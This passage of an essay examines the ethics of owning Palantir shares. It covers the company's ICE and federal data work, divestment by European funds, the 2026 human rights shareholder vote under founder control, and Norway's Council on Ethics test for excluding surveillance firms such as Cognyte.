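Lonsdale's best-known argument concerns ICE, which enforces immigration law inside the United States. If Palantir refused to work with the government, he writes, "ICE wouldn't go away". He argues that the country would pay far more for another system that did the job less well and protected privacy less, because a rival would not have spent years building safeguards.

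The first part is true, since ICE existed before it bought Palantir's software. The second is plausible. But Lonsdale treats the rival's inefficiency as a drawback, and for someone worried about tyranny it might be a benefit. Suppose an agency with a clumsy system detains 100 people a month, 20 of them wrongly. With a better system it detains 300, 30 of them wrongly. The error rate has halved, but the number of people wrongly detained has risen by half. If the policy itself is unjust, greater efficiency makes things worse even when every detention follows the rules. The argument that a rival would be worse works only if the gain in protection outweighs the gain in reach, and Lonsdale doesn't compare the two.

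He also claims that Palantir is far ahead of its rivals. The truer this is, the less plausible it is that ICE could have bought the same power elsewhere.

Palantir's description of its work for ICE is out of date. In the reply quoted earlier, the company said that it worked with only one of the agency's sub-directorates, Homeland Security Investigations, which deals with crimes such as smuggling and trafficking. A different branch detains and deports people. But in April 2025, ICE gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help officials choose whom to deport and track who has left the country. The separation between criminal investigations and deportations had limited Palantir's role, but no one outside the company and ICE could require them to maintain it.

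Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, defended the work to Douthat in October 2025. According to a summary of the interview in Working Immigrants' *Palantir's immigration work* (2025), Sankar said that immigration enforcement combined with oversight strengthens democracy. He said the software connects records that the department already holds, such as border encounters and applications for benefits. Douthat replied that Palantir was giving a lot of power to people whom some do not trust.

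Karp has argued that a small group of unusual Americans in the San Francisco Bay Area should not impose its values on everyone else, and that Palantir will work within the rules that democratic societies choose. This argument has considerable merit. Many people who want Palantir to refuse ICE would be alarmed if technology executives also refused to help enforce tax or environmental law. Lonsdale agrees "within limits," which he does not specify. But Palantir does judge some of its customers. Karp told Lev-Ram that it had turned away a tobacco company for fear that the company would use the software to find vulnerable communities to sell to. Palantir can also consider how a police force would use its software.

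Palantir's alumni disagree about where the limit lies. In May 2025, thirteen former employees signed a public letter against the company's work for the Trump administration. Lonsdale had been nervous about what some controversial allies of the United States might do with the system, because the company was encouraged to work with them in its early years. He did not anticipate the protests over ICE, which suggests that founders can think hard about misuse and still prepare for the wrong kind.

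### The comparison with China

Lonsdale cites China as an example of how a state can abuse big data when there are no clear rules and boundaries. He calls it "an unacceptable big brother state" and contrasts it with the United States, where he says Palantir's tools come with accountability.

China is a fair warning, but it is an awkward example for Palantir's defenders. Lonsdale says that, as far as he can tell, China does not yet have anything like Palantir. If he is right, a government can build an oppressive surveillance state without such software, and owning it does not make a democracy safe. Lonsdale attributes the difference to rules and boundaries, which courts and legislatures have to supply. The comparison is therefore a reason to defend those institutions. It supports funding Palantir only if American agencies need the software to compete with China, and that is an argument about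 military power, not civil liberties at home.

A reader who shares Thiel's fear may still find the military argument persuasive, because the world might be more likely to end up under one government if China alone had the best tools. But Thiel has also named America as a natural candidate for the world state, so he cannot assume that whatever helps America is safe.

### The 2025 reports on merging federal data

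At the end of May 2025, the *New York Times* reported that Palantir was helping the Trump administration combine data across federal agencies. *As Palantir’s Role in Government Grows, So Does the Need* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recounts that the effort followed an executive order against "bureaucratic duplication and inefficiency". According to related coverage summarised by Israel Hayom (2025), Palantir was negotiating with the Social Security Administration and the tax service. Critics feared a central database of Americans' personal information.

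Palantir called the article "blatantly untrue". On 3 June it said that it "never collects data to unlawfully surveil Americans" and that its Foundry software has detailed security protections. Lonsdale added in a post, quoted by Gizmodo, that Palantir is a platform and not a database.

Palantir was entitled to correct the critics who had written as if it were compiling its own files on the public. But its denial that it collects data does not address the main objection, which was to the government combining data. The word "unlawfully" also weakens the denial, because a government can change what is lawful, and the registration of Jews in the Netherlands, for example, followed a published decree.

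A critic can argue that Palantir makes persecution easier without accusing the company of spying. For most of American history, the tax office, the benefits office and the immigration service kept separate records that were tedious to compare. Nobody designed this as a safeguard, but it protected people because an official who wanted to persecute someone had to ask several agencies for help and wait for each one. Palantir's software removes that obstacle. The protections that replace it are permissions and logs, and the customer controls both.

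Palantir's defenders can reply that separate records never stopped officials from ruining lives. An agency with scattered data still makes decisions, using incomplete files and unlogged searches. Fraudsters and terrorists also benefit from the gaps. A single system with permissions and a reliable log at least gives a judge something to examine, as in Hesse, where the police kept the software but had to accept a stricter law.

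Both accounts can be correct, because they apply under different governments. Where courts and inspectors are independent, Palantir's safeguards probably make ordinary abuse easier to detect than it would be with cruder software. Under the ruler Thiel says he fears most, who answers to nobody, the safeguards would offer very little protection, and the software could still find people quickly. Funding Palantir may nonetheless have been right, since it may have prevented many attacks and the chance of a world dictator may be tiny. But Thiel needs a reason other than the safeguards to think he is not helping the Antichrist, and he gave Douthat none.

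Thiel's responsibility has also grown with time. In 2004 he could foresee that the technology might be misused, but he could hardly have foreseen a particular deportation system two decades later. By 2025 the contracts were public, and he chaired the board of the company that had signed them. He has far more influence over the company than an ordinary shareholder. If he has used it to press for stricter limits on government customers, he has not said so publicly.

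Outsiders have little chance of learning how well the existing limits work. In a March 2026 letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Palantir (2026) defended its policy of engaging with governments but said that contracts and commercial confidentiality restrict how specific it can be. Some of that secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of searches would help the people investigators are looking for. But an independent auditor with a security clearance could examine the logs without publishing them. Levine's *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment*, written on behalf of New York City, asks the board for an outside review.

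## Palantir's outside shareholders and the choice to sell or vote

Thiel made his early investment in Palantir in what economists call the primary market, where the money goes to the company, and Palantir spent it on developing software. Someone who buys Palantir shares on the Nasdaq today pays another shareholder, not the company. Most of the funds now facing calls to divest bought their shares in this secondary market.

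If a pension fund buys $10 million of Palantir shares from a hedge fund, the hedge fund gets the cash and Palantir gets none. Palantir also loses no money if the pension fund sells the shares a year later. Palantir raised no money even when it went public in September 2020, because it chose a direct listing, in which existing holders sell their shares and the company issues no new ones. Soros Fund Management, which had invested while Palantir was private, sold its stake after the listing, long after Palantir had spent any money it received from the fund.

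Later buyers do help such companies indirectly. Venture investors back young firms in the hope of selling their shares at a profit, so strong demand for listed surveillance companies encourages people to fund new ones. A high share price also makes it easier to pay staff in stock. Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that executives, employees and directors had options, stock units and similar rights over about 205 million shares at the end of 2025. But one fund's purchase adds very little to either effect.

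### The funds that sold

The Norwegian asset manager Storebrand explained in detail why it sold its Palantir shares. Its *Sustainable Investment Review Q3 2024* (2024) says that Palantir supplied Israeli forces with products, including predictive policing systems, that supported the surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. The systems were supposed to identify people likely to commit "lone wolf" attacks so that the authorities could arrest them first. Storebrand objected that these predictions rested on statistical profiles rather than on anything a person had done, and that Israel has a history of detaining Palestinians without charge or trial. The Norwegian government had also warned companies in March 2024 that they could contribute to violations of international law by doing business in Israeli settlements.

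Storebrand first wrote to Palantir in April 2024 and got no reply, even after sending reminders. It published its decision to sell on 23 October. The stake was worth about $24 million, according to Spezzati and Fouche (2024), in *Thiel's Palantir dumped by Norwegian investor over work for Israel*. Storebrand managed more than $90 billion in total. Palantir's share price more than tripled between the sale and June 2026, so Storebrand's clients probably gave up tens of millions of dollars in gains.

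ABP, the Dutch pension fund for civil servants and teachers, sold a stake roughly forty times larger and said much less about the sale. In January 2026 the investigative website Follow the Money reported that the fund had €825 million in Palantir. Erasmus Magazine's *Pension fund ABP dumped US government bonds* also covered a petition by some of ABP's members against the holding. On 2 April, Dutch News' *Dutch civil service pension fund has ditched its Palantir stake* (2026) reported that ABP had sold its shares. A spokesman confirmed the sale but said only that ABP weighs "returns, risk, costs, and how sustainable and responsible an investment is".

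That wording doesn't mention human rights, although people often describe the sale as a human rights decision, as a Dutch member of parliament did in a written question to the government. Aerdts (2026), in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, replied that ABP considers human rights along with returns, costs and other factors, and that the decision belonged to its board. ABP (2026) said in the minutes of a 23 April meeting that it may stop investing in a company when engagement (private pressure) has no effect. The minutes do not name Palantir, but they show that the body representing ABP's members and employers was worried about the fund's returns, which had fallen behind the benchmark.

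ABP may therefore have sold for ethical reasons, financial reasons or both. The board said at the same meeting that information about particular holdings can be market-sensitive, which may be why it said so little. But when an investor sells without giving a reason, the company doesn't learn what it would have to change to win the investor back. Storebrand sold a much smaller stake but gave Palantir a clearer message.

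Other European investors also sold Palantir shares. The Dutch investment manager Cardano sold 5.9 million, almost 90% of its holding, in the first quarter of 2026. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cardano responds regarding Palantir investments* (2026) values the sold shares at more than $840 million and quotes Cardano as saying that it had reclassified some investments after a sustainability review. The Belgian bank Argenta reportedly removed Palantir from all its funds.

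But many others were buying. Grasso (2026) reported in *100+ European asset managers and banks criticised for investing in Palantir* that Norges Bank, which manages Norway's wealth fund, had raised its holding by 60% to almost 29 million shares, worth $5.1 billion, by the end of 2025. The increase was worth about $1.9 billion, roughly as much as ABP and Cardano sold between them.

### The vote of 3 June 2026

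Norges Bank has its own procedure for excluding companies, but it kept its Palantir shares and voted. Before the annual meeting, it announced that it would support two shareholder proposals, one on human rights and one on political donations. The Next Web's *Norway's $2.3tn fund backs a human-rights review at Palantir* describes this as a way to express concern without selling.

The human rights proposal came from a Catholic order, the Congregation of the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace. It asked Palantir's board to publish a human rights impact assessment, a study of how the use of a company's products affects or could affect people's rights. Such assessments are part of human rights due diligence, a company's process for finding, preventing and reporting harm to people's rights. The proposal, which PRI's *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies* (2026) reproduces, let the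 board leave out proprietary information.

The board recommended voting against the proposal. It argued that an assessment would provide no "materially useful information" and mentioned its confidentiality obligations, according to Global Sisters Report (2026). New York City's pension funds, the Californian public pension fund CalPERS and the British asset manager L&G joined Norges Bank in voting for the proposal, which received 12.47% of the votes.

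The proposal had almost no chance of passing because of the voting rights of Palantir's founders. The company has three classes of shares. A Class A share carries one vote and a Class B share carries ten. Thiel, Karp and their co-founder Stephen Cohen also have about a million Class F shares, held in a trust. On a proposal like this one, the Class F shares get however many votes are needed to bring the founders' total to 49.999999% of the votes at the meeting. If more outside shareholders turn up, each Class F share gets more votes, up to about 1,260 in 2026.

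The founders and their affiliates owned only about 7% of Palantir's shares when the company drew up the list of eligible voters. They keep their special votes as long as they together own at least 100 million shares or equivalent securities, which is about 4% of the company. Any two of the three founders can decide how the Class F shares vote. A proposal that the founders oppose can pass only if nearly every other vote supports it, and even then it usually does not bind the board.

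### How the proposal's supporters arrived at 56%

Investor Advocates for Social Justice (2026), a group that worked with the sisters on the proposal, announced that 56% of Palantir's non-insider shareholders had supported it. The group calculated this figure by assuming that founders, executives and directors had all voted against the proposal and subtracting their votes from the total. The assumption is reasonable, since all three founders sit on the board that opposed the proposal.

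But 56% is almost certainly too high. The founders had 50 of every 100 votes at the meeting. If they all voted against, the 12.5 votes in favour were 25% of the other 50. Excluding the other executives and directors as well raises the figure only to about 26%. For it to reach 56%, outside shareholders would have had to cast only about 22 of every 100 votes.

The group based its calculation on the proxy statement's table of insiders' holdings, which seems to be the source of the error. The table includes 59.5 million Class B shares that insiders did not yet own but could obtain within sixty days through options and stock units. Those shares would carry 595 million votes, but nobody could cast them in June. Counting them as votes against the proposal makes the number of outside votes look much smaller than it was.

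Support from a quarter of the outside votes is still substantial. Investor Advocates for Social Justice notes that BlackRock, Vanguard and two other large asset managers own more than 22% of Palantir. It also cites research showing that BlackRock and Vanguard opposed nearly all shareholder proposals in 2025. If they did the same here, support among the remaining outside investors was well above a quarter.

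Palantir still refuses the assessment and says that binding confidentiality agreements prevent it. The proposal's supporters reply that the UN's principles on business and human rights, which Palantir's own policy endorses, allow a company to adjust what it publishes but do not excuse it from examining the harm. The supporters have the better argument, because confidentiality is a good reason for keeping the details of a military contract out of a public report, but not for refusing to commission an assessment and publish a summary.

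The sisters filed the proposal again in October 2026. Under thresholds that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2020, a company may leave out a repeated proposal if it received less than 5% of the vote the first time, 15% the second or 25% the third. Palantir's founders have half the votes, so without their support a proposal needs 30% of the other votes to reach 15% of the total, and half of them to reach 25%. If those thresholds still apply, the founders' votes could eventually stop other shareholders from raising the question.

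### How little selling changes a company's cost of capital

If enough investors divest from a company, they could harm it by raising its cost of capital, the return that investors demand for financing it. When some investors refuse to own the company's shares, others have to own more of them. They accept the extra risk only if the price falls far enough to offer a higher expected return. The company may then drop projects that are no longer profitable enough.

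The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated the size of this effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). For a target whose returns are about as volatile as those of the whole market, their result is approximately:

**rise in cost of capital = P × s × (1 − c²) × d ÷ (1 − d)**

P is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets, s is the target's fraction of the market's total value, and d is the fraction of all invested wealth held by people who refuse to own the target. The correlation between the target's returns and those of other shares is c. The closer c is to 1, the more easily the remaining investors can offset their extra risk by holding fewer similar shares.

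If investors with a fifth of all wealth refused to own Palantir, far more than have done so, its cost of capital would rise by 6 × 0.005 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.006 percentage points. This assumes that P is 6 percentage points, that Palantir makes up 0.5% of the market and that its correlation with other shares is 0.5.

Palantir's shares are much more volatile than the market, which makes the effect larger. If their price swings are four times as wide, the effect in the same model is sixteen times as large, or 0.09 percentage points. A project that had to earn 10% a year would then have to earn 10.09%, and few managers would cancel it for that reason. Even if investors with half of all wealth refused to own Palantir, the rise would be only 0.36 points.

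Berk and van Binsbergen also looked at companies that entered or left the leading US index of socially responsible shares, and found no detectable effect on the companies' cost of capital. They concluded that investors who want to change companies should buy shares and use their rights as owners.

Their model may understate the effect because it assumes that other investors readily buy what divesters sell. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen argued in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021) that many funds keep fairly fixed proportions of their money in particular assets, so buying and selling move prices much more than standard models predict. But Palantir is profitable and has little need to sell new shares, so a lower price would make its owners poorer and its stock awards less attractive to staff long before it stopped the company from developing software.

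Daily price movements are a poor guide to the effects of selling or voting. Globes' *Norwegian firm disinvests from Palantir over Israel ties* reported that the shares rose 3% on the Friday when Storebrand's exit was in the news. They fell 5.76% around the 2026 annual meeting, which an industry report attributed to the defeat of the shareholder proposals. Palantir's price often moves that much for unrelated reasons.

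The campaign against apartheid is a better test because it was much larger and lasted for years. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999), Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Christopher Wazzan studied share prices around announcements of divestment by institutions, company withdrawals from South Africa and sanctions legislation. They found little discernible effect on companies with South African operations or on South Africa's own financial markets. Investors may have expected some of the announcements, in which case prices would have moved earlier. The study did not measure the campaign's political effects, such as the stigma it attached to the regime.

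Withholding new money from South Africa seems to have had much more effect than selling shares. In 1985 Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. The rand fell sharply and the government suspended repayment of much of its foreign debt. The banks were worried about unrest and their own losses as well as apartheid, but their decision deprived borrowers of money they needed. A pension fund that sells listed shares does not deprive the company of money in this way.

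### Why founder control weakens the case for voting

In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared divestment and consumer boycotts with shareholder votes. In their model, voting produces the best outcome for society if most investors care even slightly about other people, while divestment and boycotts do so only if everybody cares a great deal.

Voting lets each shareholder do the right thing at little cost to herself. Suppose safeguards would cost a company $100 million and prevent $300 million of harm to outsiders. A saver who owns a millionth of the company would lose $100. Even if she cares only a thousandth as much about a stranger's dollar as about her own, preventing the harm is worth $300,000 to her, so she votes for the safeguards. If she sells instead, someone who cares less can buy her shares at almost the same price, and the company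 has little reason to change.

This argument assumes that ordinary shareholders can win a vote, but at Palantir they can't. The founders also have much more to lose than a diversified saver does. Thiel owns about 4% of the company, so safeguards costing $100 million would cost him about $4 million. Broccardo and her co-authors found that exit works better than voting when most investors are purely selfish. Founder control may have much the same result, because in both cases the people who would vote for change can't win. Even if exit works better than voting at Palantir, the figures above suggest that its financial effect would be tiny.

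Unlike outside shareholders, Thiel had a realistic chance of getting the human rights proposal passed. If he and either Karp or Cohen had supported it, the founders' half of the votes and the 12.47% in favour would have given it a majority of about 62%. His warnings about state surveillance gave him a reason to want an independent assessment, and one would have been little burden to him, but the board he chairs advised shareholders to vote against the proposal.

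### What divestment may do through reputation, staff and customers

Divestment can also damage a company's reputation, which might cost it employees and customers. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investor pressure on Palantir builds* (2026) lists several such problems at Palantir. In 2019 students from 17 universities pledged not to work there. British health officials reportedly warned in 2025 that public distrust of Palantir would limit use of its software in the National Health Service, so its contract would not be good value. In March 2026 clients in New York reportedly decided not to renew their contracts because of the risk to their own reputations.

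Karp acknowledged in March 2024 that employees had left Palantir over his public support for Israel, and said he expected more to leave. Levine told the board that Palantir's immigration contracts might make it harder to recruit and keep staff.

It is hard to credit divestment with any of this, because the students signed their pledge five years before Storebrand sold, and Karp was speaking seven months before Storebrand announced its decision. Campaigns against Palantir's contracts probably drove away some staff and customers directly and persuaded some investors to sell. Divestment may have made those campaigns more credible, since a pension fund is harder to dismiss as a group of activists, but nobody has measured how much.

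ABP's sale had one traceable consequence. The member of parliament who asked about it wanted the Dutch government to follow ABP's example and check publicly whether its own dealings with companies like Palantir met Dutch and European standards. Aerdts replied that only the police and the armed forces used Palantir's software, and that the police used it solely to fight serious organised crime and prevent attacks. Ministers had disclosed this use in earlier answers. The government did not promise to publish such checks or cancel a contract.

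Reputational pressure also affects some customers much more than others. A hospital or a city council may leave a supplier that its patients or voters distrust, but ICE and the Israeli army are unlikely to drop Palantir because a Dutch pension fund has sold its shares. If the pressure drives away mainly civilian customers, Palantir will be smaller but perhaps no less dangerous, and it will depend more on the security agencies whose use of its software most worries critics.

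### Whether a shareholder who changes nothing is still responsible

Susan Francois, the sister who led the filing, objects to the profits themselves. She asked Global Sisters Report why her order would want to profit from companies that harm vulnerable people. Her objection would stand even if selling had no effect on Palantir, because someone can benefit from a wrong without contributing to it.

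An outside shareholder usually contributes very little to any abuse, and by Katz's reasoning perhaps too little to make the investment wrong. Norges Bank paid billions of dollars for its 29 million shares, but little or none of that money went to Palantir. Thiel helped create the company and still helps control it, so he bears far more responsibility for what its customers do.

Voting is a more direct contribution than owning shares. A fund that votes against a human rights assessment helps the board avoid examining possible abuse, even if the founders would have won without its vote. A fund that says it is staying to influence Palantir also has to use that influence. In May 2026, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked 14 investors about their holdings, and nine replied. They said they had variously written to the company, held private talks, voted against directors or, in one case,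 reclassified the company and sold. None of this has yet persuaded Palantir to publish an assessment.

A large fund could sell nearly all its Palantir shares, state its reasons as Storebrand did, and keep enough to go on filing shareholder proposals. The SEC's 2020 rules let an investor file a proposal after owning $25,000 of a company's shares for a year. The fund would lose votes, which matter little while the founders control half the total. It might also lose some access to executives and some public attention, since a question from an owner with $5 billion at stake is harder to ignore.

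## Norway's wealth fund and its test for contributing to abuse

Norway has spent more than twenty years trying to define when a shareholder shares responsibility for a company's wrongdoing. Its wealth fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, invests the country's oil revenue and owns shares in more than 7,000 companies in nearly 70 countries, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). From 2004 to 2025, a Council on Ethics made up of five outside experts investigated some of these companies and recommended which to exclude. The finance ministry made the final decision until 2015, when Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, took over.

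The Council named the company, set out the evidence and applied a written test, so anyone can check its reasoning. ABP, by contrast, sold its Palantir shares without saying what Palantir had done wrong.

### Where the test came from

A committee led by the law professor Hans Petter Graver proposed the fund's first ethical guidelines in 2003. It thought that even a small shareholder could be complicit in a company's wrongs, but it did not want to blame shareholders for everything that happens there. It therefore counted an investor as complicit only if the investor could foresee the wrongful act and the act had a systematic or causal link to the company's operations. A mine's shareholders would be complicit if the mine regularly hired a militia that assaulted the neighbours and newspapers had reported it, but not if a mine worker assaulted a neighbour one evening.

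Neither condition depends on whether the investor's money makes a difference. The Council never had to estimate r, the share of the money that others would have supplied anyway, because exclusion was meant to keep Norwegians from profiting from grave wrongs. Norges Bank tried to change companies by other means, mainly votes and meetings.

The Council worked out the details in its early cases. In 2005 it considered the French oil company Total, which had built a pipeline in Burma. Soldiers had guarded the pipeline and used forced labour to help prepare for it. The Council thought Total had probably known about the abuses of the 1990s, but it did not recommend exclusion because construction had finished and it saw too little risk of new abuses. It also did not think earning money for an oppressive government was enough to make a company complicit.

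At that time the Council also required that the abuse serve the company's interests or make its work easier. This requirement suits cases about companies that build pipelines, but not cases about software suppliers, because secret police who torture a dissident do so for their own reasons. In 2020 a second committee, led by former Council chair Ola Mestad, interpreted contribution more broadly than complicity in criminal law, so that a company can contribute to abuses by its customers or business partners without breaking any law itself.

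The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude Cognyte Software Ltd from investment* (2022) shows that the test had come to require three things. The company's operations had to be linked to the abuse. The company had to have contributed actively, or known about the abuse and done nothing to prevent it. The abuse also had to be continuing, or there had to be an "unacceptable risk" of more. The Council did not have to decide whether any state had broken international law.

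### The evidence against Cognyte

Cognyte is an Israeli company that sells surveillance software to governments and businesses. It had over 1,000 customers in more than 100 countries, and governments supplied most of its revenue. At the end of 2021 the fund owned 0.87% of Cognyte, a stake worth 79 million kroner (about $9 million), or less than a hundred-thousandth of the fund's value.

Cognyte was part of Verint until February 2021, and most of the allegations concerned Verint. The Council on Ethics counted them against Cognyte because the company had taken over Verint's surveillance business, including its staff and customers. About 90% of Cognyte's revenue came from existing customers.

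The Council worked from published reports and had no access to secret contracts. For South Sudan it relied mainly on Amnesty International, which said it had seen documents showing payments to Verint. For three other countries it relied on a 2018 investigation by the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*.

| Country | What Verint reportedly supplied, or how customers used it | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | Interception equipment and support, for which a telecoms company paid at least $762,236 in 2015–2017 at the authorities' behest | Amnesty International |
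| Azerbaijan | Spyware and intelligence software; someone there asked how to discover people's "sexual inclinations" through Facebook | *Haaretz* |
| Indonesia | Systems that customers used to map activists for LGBT rights; a second informant described surveillance of religious minorities | *Haaretz* |
| Bahrain | Systems that the government used partly to watch people on social media | *Haaretz* |

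The Council also cited evidence that these governments had abused the kinds of people they were watching. A UN panel wrote in 2016 that Israeli interception equipment had significantly improved the ability of South Sudan's security services to find and illegally seize people. The panel's letter, as the Council quotes it, does not name Verint. In Bahrain, officials reportedly tortured opponents after using surveillance services from a different supplier.

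The recommendation doesn't link any Verint product to a particular victim, and much of its case relies on one newspaper investigation. A criminal court would require much more evidence, but the Council was only deciding whether the fund should keep its shares, and a wrong decision would have done Cognyte little harm. Requiring proof of individual cases would also have favoured the most secretive companies, because customers use these products covertly and victims rarely learn which one was used on them.

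The most recent evidence concerned Cognyte itself. In December 2021 Meta, which owns Facebook, reported that Cognyte had run fake profiles on its platforms to trick people and collect data about them. Meta deleted about 100 accounts and said the targets included journalists and politicians. It listed customers in nine countries, including Serbia, Kenya, Mexico and Thailand.

### What Cognyte knew and how it answered

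The Council on Ethics concluded that Cognyte "must have known" that some of its customers were guilty of extremely serious abuses. This claim is weaker than saying Cognyte knew about a particular arrest, but easier to defend. Human rights groups had reported on these governments for years, and Cognyte customised its software for customers, trained their staff and maintained their systems. The Council also thought anyone selling such products could foresee that customers might use them against political opponents and minorities.

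The Council and Cognyte wrote to each other from July 2021 to June 2022. Cognyte said that it was one of the most responsible companies in its sector and that its products promoted human rights by preventing crime and terrorism, but that it could not fully protect itself against misuse. The Council accepted that the products might prevent crime, but saw this as compatible with their use for serious abuses. Cognyte had shown that p in the earlier formula was above zero, but the Council was asking about h.

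Cognyte said it could not comment on specific allegations. It told the Council that Meta had not taken "any actions against Cognyte", but did not answer when asked whether Meta had warned it, banned it or deleted its accounts. In its annual report, Cognyte acknowledged Meta's finding that it had broken the platforms' rules, and discussed human rights mainly as a threat to its reputation.

The Council on Ethics most wanted to know how Cognyte would avoid taking part in future abuses, and it received "only superficial answers". Those answers probably mattered as much as the evidence from abroad. If Cognyte had been able to describe how it vets customers and name some it had refused or cut off, the Council would have had a reason to think the risk was falling. The Council recommended exclusion on 17 June 2022, and Norges Bank announced it on 15 December.

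### Hikvision and Xinjiang

The Council on Ethics had advised the fund to exclude a surveillance company once before, on 18 September 2020. The company was Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker that had won five contracts in 2017 to build police surveillance systems in Xinjiang, where Chinese authorities were detaining Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale. The Council later cited the case as a precedent for its view that developing and selling surveillance equipment can enable serious abuse.

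Hikvision's link to abuse was much clearer than Cognyte's. Hikvision sells cameras to many customers, but the contracts at issue were all for police surveillance in one region. They described what the company was to build, and by 2020 the detentions there were widely known. The cameras' purpose was to watch this population, so the Council did not have to infer from a government's general record that it might misuse them.

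Norges Bank nevertheless took stronger public action against Cognyte than against Hikvision. It never announced a formal exclusion of Hikvision, and the fund had already sold its shares by the time the Council published its advice. The sale stopped the fund from profiting from Hikvision, as an exclusion would have. But Norges Bank can buy the shares back after a sale, whereas an excluded company stays on a public list, which other investors often copy, until the bank revokes the exclusion.

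### How much blame a small shareholder bears

The Council's approach to ownership resembles Christopher Kutz's view that taking part in a wrong matters more than making a difference to it. One of his main examples is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which thousands of airmen took part. The firestorm would have been about as deadly if any one of them had not flown, but Kutz holds each airman accountable because each intentionally did his part in the raid.

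The fund takes part in Cognyte's business far less deliberately than a bombardier takes part in a raid. It buys shares in almost every large listed company, 7,000 in all, and its managers may have only a vague idea of what Cognyte makes. Kutz's account fits the fund better once the Council has reported, because the managers then know what Cognyte does, and if they keep the shares, they do so deliberately.

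In *Ethical Investing* (2001), Avery Kolers also asks when it is permissible to participate in an investment. On such a view, investors aren't excused because someone else would take their place, just as a member of a club that bars Jews isn't excused because others are waiting to join.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin give more weight to how much a person contributes. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) they propose a formula for the blame that attaches to helping with a wrong, which in simplified form is:

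**blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)**

R is how responsible the helper is for helping, which depends on how freely they acted and how much they knew. B is how bad the main wrong is, C is how much the help contributed to it, and S is how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 100 and that Cognyte has an R of 0.5, a C of 0.2 and an S of 0, because it has no wish to see anyone tortured. Its blame is then 0.5 × 100 × 0.2, or 10. If the fund is equally responsible and contributes 0.87% as much as Cognyte, its blame is 0.087. That is probably still too high, because a fund that buys shares from another shareholder gives the company no money.

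On these numbers, owning Cognyte is a very small wrong, but avoiding it also cost the fund very little, because the 79 million kroner stake was a trivial part of its portfolio. Weighing the wrong against the cost is harder for a company such as Microsoft, which makes up a noticeable share of the market. Someone who agrees with Lepora and Goodin could reasonably exclude Cognyte and keep Microsoft, even if customers had misused both companies' products. Kutz's account makes it much harder to treat the two companies differently.

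### Why a future tyranny falls outside the test

An unacceptable risk of future abuse was enough for exclusion, but the Council judged that risk mainly from what a company and its customers had already done. It could recommend dropping a company that sold software to South Sudan's security service because that service had a record of abuse. If a company sold the same software to a police force in a stable democracy, the Council would have found no abuse to cite, even if the software would be ideal for a dictator who took power in 2040. The Dutch population register would also have passed this test in 1938, because it had not yet been used for abuse.

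This limit makes sense because a future tyrant could use almost anything, including tax records, mobile phones and electricity meters, so a fund that avoided everything useful to one would own very few companies. The Council could ask Cognyte about Amnesty's documents, but no company can answer an accusation about a government that doesn't exist yet. Without the limit, a Norwegian public body would also have to announce which democracies it expected to collapse, with little evidence for its forecasts.

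Judging companies by their expected number of victims would depend heavily on guesswork. Suppose one company's software helps a dictatorship wrongly imprison 1,000 people. Another company sells to a democracy, where there is a 1% chance that a tyrant will inherit the software and use it to imprison a million. The second company's expected number of victims is 10,000, ten times the first company's total. If the chance is really 0.01%, the expected number falls to 100, a tenth of the first company's total, and nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth.

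The argument against waiting for a record of abuse is that it means acting too late. By the time a government becomes an abusive customer, it already has the software, the data and people trained to use them, and selling shares won't take these away. The worst harms may also come from systems first used by democratic governments. If investors always treat democratic customers as safe, they will help finance the systems that would be most useful to a tyrant who later took power.

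Reuters reported in January 2023 that Cognyte had won a tender to sell interception spyware to a state-backed telecoms firm in Myanmar about a month before the army overthrew the elected government in February 2021. Although nobody could have been sure a coup was coming, the army had driven some 700,000 Rohingya out of the country in 2017 and still controlled the ministries in charge of the police and the borders. The Council's test could have covered this sale without speculation about distant regimes, because the likely abuser already had a record of abuse and considerable power.

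The Council was right to leave a purely hypothetical regime out of a test for contribution. In Lepora and Goodin's formula, R would be very low for someone who knew only in general terms that governments can change. But the same sale could make a lasting tyranny more likely. Passing the Council's test therefore does not show that an investment is safe, and someone who fears such a tyranny needs another way to assess the risk.

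The fund could exclude companies that make a few specific surveillance products, such as software that sorts faces by ethnicity, whoever the customer is. Norway's guidelines already exclude makers of certain weapons, such as cluster munitions, on this basis. In August 2021 a group of UN experts called for a halt to all sales of surveillance technology until states had agreed on rules for it. The Council on Ethics took no position on that proposal. A product rule works best for tools with few legitimate uses, so it would do little about Palantir's software or a population register.

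### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The Council lost its power to recommend exclusions after a dispute over companies linked to Israel. In August 2025 the fund announced that it had dropped five Israeli companies and the American manufacturer Caterpillar, whose bulldozers had demolished homes in Gaza. The US authorities reacted immediately and strongly, according to *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk* (Wergeland and Lydersen, 2026). Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, then called for a review of the rules.

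On 7 November 2025 the government appointed a committee to review the fund's ethical framework, according to Regjeringen's *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026). Interim guidelines of the same date stopped the Council from recommending exclusions during the review. So when Norges Bank voted for a human rights assessment at Palantir in June 2026, the Council could not have recommended excluding the company, whatever it had found.

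Cecilie Hellestveit, one of the five members who signed the Cognyte recommendation, resigned from the Council in protest after eleven years as a member. She told Yttredal (2026), in *Hvorfor bytte ut et vinnerlag?*, that the fund now had no ethical management. In her view, the old system had let Norway grow rich without profiting from the blood of the world's wretched.

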